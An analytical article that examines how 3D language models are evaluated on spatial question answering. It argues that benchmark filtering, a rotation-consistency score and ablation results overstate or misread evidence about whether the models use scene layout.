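| GPT4Scene | 63.3% | 36.9% |
| Chat-Scene | 57.2% | 22.1% |
| LEO | 52.2% | 19.1% |
| 3D-LLM | 49.6% | 10.4% |
| Chat-3D v2 | 48.1% | 9.7% |

Part of this drop comes from the filtering itself, because it removes only questions that the tested models got right. If a model and its blind version both guess at random on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, both will be right on about 250, which the filter removes. The model will also be right on about 250 that the blind version got wrong, so its score falls from about 50% to 250 out of 750, or 33%, even though the model hasn't changed and the remaining questions are no harder.

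The filter can't explain all of the drop, because Chat-3D v2 and GPT4Scene weren't used in the filtering and still lost 38 and 26 points. GPT4Scene did best on both tests, but it works from video frames and has no point-cloud encoder, so its lead isn't evidence that point clouds help.

LEO's blind version scored 13.6% on Real-3DQA. The filter removed every question that LEO got right both with and without the scene, so the remaining correct answers should not overlap. LEO with the scene got about 284 questions right that the blind version got wrong, and the blind version got about 202 right that LEO with the scene got wrong. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (McNemar's statistic is 13.8), so the scene did help. But the net gain was only about 82 questions, because most of the changes between right and wrong cancelled out.

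### Training that gives more weight to the scene

Ma and colleagues also tried to make models rely more on the scene by changing how much each training answer counts. They first train a blind model. For every token of a correct answer, they then compare how surprising the blind model and the model in training find that token, given only the text. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the token:

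weight = surprise of the blind model / surprise of the model in training

Suppose the model in training gives "window" and "desk" a probability of 50% each, which is a surprise of 0.69 for both. If the blind model gives "window" 90% and "desk" 5%, its surprise is 0.11 for "window" and 3.0 for "desk", and the weights are about 0.15 and 4.3. The answer that is harder to guess, "desk", then counts almost thirty times as much as "window".

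| Model and test | Ordinary training | Reweighted training |
|---|---|---|
| LEO, Real-3DQA | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| Chat-Scene, Real-3DQA | 22.1% | 33.9% |
| LEO, SQA3D | 52.2% | 48.2% |
| Chat-Scene, SQA3D | 57.2% | 48.9% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the losses on SQA3D to the models giving up shortcuts. Chat-Scene got 591 questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 441 of those were questions the filter had removed. Both models also attended more to the scene tokens, but a model can attend heavily to tokens without using them much, as happens with attention sinks.

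But the filter could produce the same pattern even if the new training taught the models nothing about space. In the coin-tossing example, a new model that also guesses would score 50% on the 750 remaining questions, 17 points more than the original. It would score lower than the original on the removed questions, all of which the original got right. A reweighted model makes different mistakes from the original, so it should also score higher on the remaining questions and lower on the removed ones. Retraining the original model in the ordinary way, from a different random start, would show how much of the 10- to 12-point gain comes from this effect.

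An independent test of the method found no benefit. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do 3D Large Language Models Really Use 3D Evidence?*, rebuilt the method for another model, SceneCOT, and trained that model on 1,650 questions of their own. It scored 69.8%, compared with 73.9% after ordinary training on the same questions. This does not refute the original finding, because they had to rebuild the method without the complete original code and their questions test different abilities.

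### The Viewpoint-Rotation Score

Real-3DQA also tests whether models can still answer correctly after the observer turns. Suppose someone faces a bin, with a table behind them and a whiteboard on their right. If they turn to face the table, the whiteboard is on their left. The question "What is on my right?" stays the same, but the description of where the person is facing changes, and so does the answer. Ma and colleagues made 750 such items, each written for the original orientation and for turns of 90, 180 and 270 degrees.

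They calculate the share of items with at least one correct answer (P₁), at least two (P₂), at least three (P₃) and all four (P₄), then take the average:

Viewpoint-Rotation Score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄) / 4

Ma and colleagues describe this as a stricter measure that penalises inconsistent answers, but it equals ordinary accuracy. An item with three correct answers counts towards P₁, P₂ and P₃, so it adds three to the total. The sum therefore counts every correct answer once, and dividing by four gives the share of all answers that are correct.

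Two models can therefore get the same score even if only one of them is perfectly consistent. For example, a model that got all four orientations right on half of the items and none right on the others would have four shares of 50% and score 50%. A model that got exactly two right on every item would have shares of 100%, 100%, 0% and 0%, and would also score 50%.

The four separate shares contain more information. Each pair in the table lists the published share first, then the share expected if a model with the same accuracy answered each orientation independently.

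| Model | Score | At least one | At least two | At least three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4Scene | 18.2% | 55.5% / 55.2% | 14.3% / 15.4% | 2.5% / 2.1% | 0.5% / 0.1% |
| LEO | 14.3% | 46.9% / 45.9% | 8.1% / 10.0% | 1.6% / 1.0% | 0.4% / 0.0% |
| Chat-Scene | 12.9% | 43.3% / 42.5% | 7.1% / 8.4% | 1.2% / 0.8% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| 3D-LLM | 9.6% | 33.2% / 33.3% | 4.1% / 4.9% | 1.1% / 0.3% | 0.1% / 0.0% |
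| Chat-3D v2 | 6.6% | 23.2% / 23.9% | 2.7% / 2.4% | 0.5% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

For GPT4Scene, the chance of getting all four wrong would be 0.818⁴, or 44.8%. The chance of getting at least one right would then be 55.2%, almost the same as the published 55.5%.

The fall from 55.5% to 0.5% mainly reflects how rarely the models were right. Ma and colleagues present it as evidence that the models break down when the viewpoint turns, but a model with 18% accuracy would show the same fall on any four unrelated questions. The low accuracy comes partly from the filtering, since the items were developed from questions that had passed it.

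The shares still partly support the claim of inconsistency. A model that could work out the layout of some rooms but not others would tend to get all four orientations right or all four wrong. If GPT4Scene always did one or the other, all its shares would be 18.2%. Instead, a correct answer in one orientation barely helps predict a correct answer in another. The models may lack a consistent representation of the room, or they may be guessing on nearly every question.

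The models may also ignore which way the observer faces and give the same answer each time. Since the right answer usually changes with the orientation, a model that did this would rarely get more than one of the four right. Four of the five models got at least two right slightly less often than they would have if their answers were independent. This fits the explanation, but the differences are small. Publishing how often each model changed its answer after the observer turned would settle the question.

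The scores for particular kinds of question are less reliable. 3D-LLM did best at judging whether an object is present, with 44.2% against 36.5% for GPT4Scene, and Ma and colleagues credit the way it encodes individual points. But all five published scores for this kind of question correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 52, which suggests that there were only 52 such questions and that 3D-LLM answered just four more of them correctly than GPT4Scene.

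### Contents and layout

Ma and colleagues tested LEO on the original SQA3D by removing different parts of its input without retraining it, which gives some indication of what the model uses from the scene. The situation is the sentence that describes where the observer stands and which way they face.

| Input | Score |
|---|---|
| Situation, question and scene | 52.2% |
| Question and scene | 51.7% |
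| Situation and question | 43.3% |
| Question only | 30.1% |

LEO's score fell by only half a point without the situation, even though phrases like "on my right" have no clear meaning without it. LEO was therefore hardly using the observer's position, at least on these questions, many of which it could answer by guessing. That would also explain its poor results with turned viewpoints, because the turn changes only the situation.

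LEO did use the scene, which added 21.6 points when the situation was missing. The situation added 13.2 points when the scene was missing, but almost nothing once LEO had the scene. The two inputs seem to provide much the same information, most likely what the room contains. For example, the point cloud shows that there is a bed, and so does a sentence about facing it. Neither gain shows that LEO located objects relative to the observer.

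Models are unreliable even about what a room contains. Zhao and colleagues asked three models whether there was a unicorn on a table in a scanned room, and two correctly said no. When asked what colour the unicorn was, all three named a colour. Their benchmark, UNICORNS, has thousands of questions with false assumptions, ambiguous references or answers that the scan can't provide. GPT4Scene, the best of six models without special training, handled 40.9% of these correctly, compared with 61.2% of ordinary questions.

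Training on such questions raised SceneCOT's score on them from 39.1% to 68.6%. The trained model scored only 32.7% without the scene, so it relied heavily on the scene. But Zhao and colleagues removed the scene only at test time. A model trained on the same questions without the scene might do much better, because the wording often shows what kind of answer is needed. For example, when a question asks what is in a closed cupboard, the answer is nearly always that the scan can't show it.

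A more direct test is to change the scene and keep the question the same. Zhao and colleagues removed keyboards from one room and moved a lamp from above a table to below it in another, and a version of SceneCOT with further training changed its answers accordingly. These were selected examples, but they show that a trained model's answer can depend on a particular object and on its position. The evidence suggests that most older models use three-dimensional input to some extent, mainly to identify what is in the room, but no one has yet shown that they use it to work out the layout.
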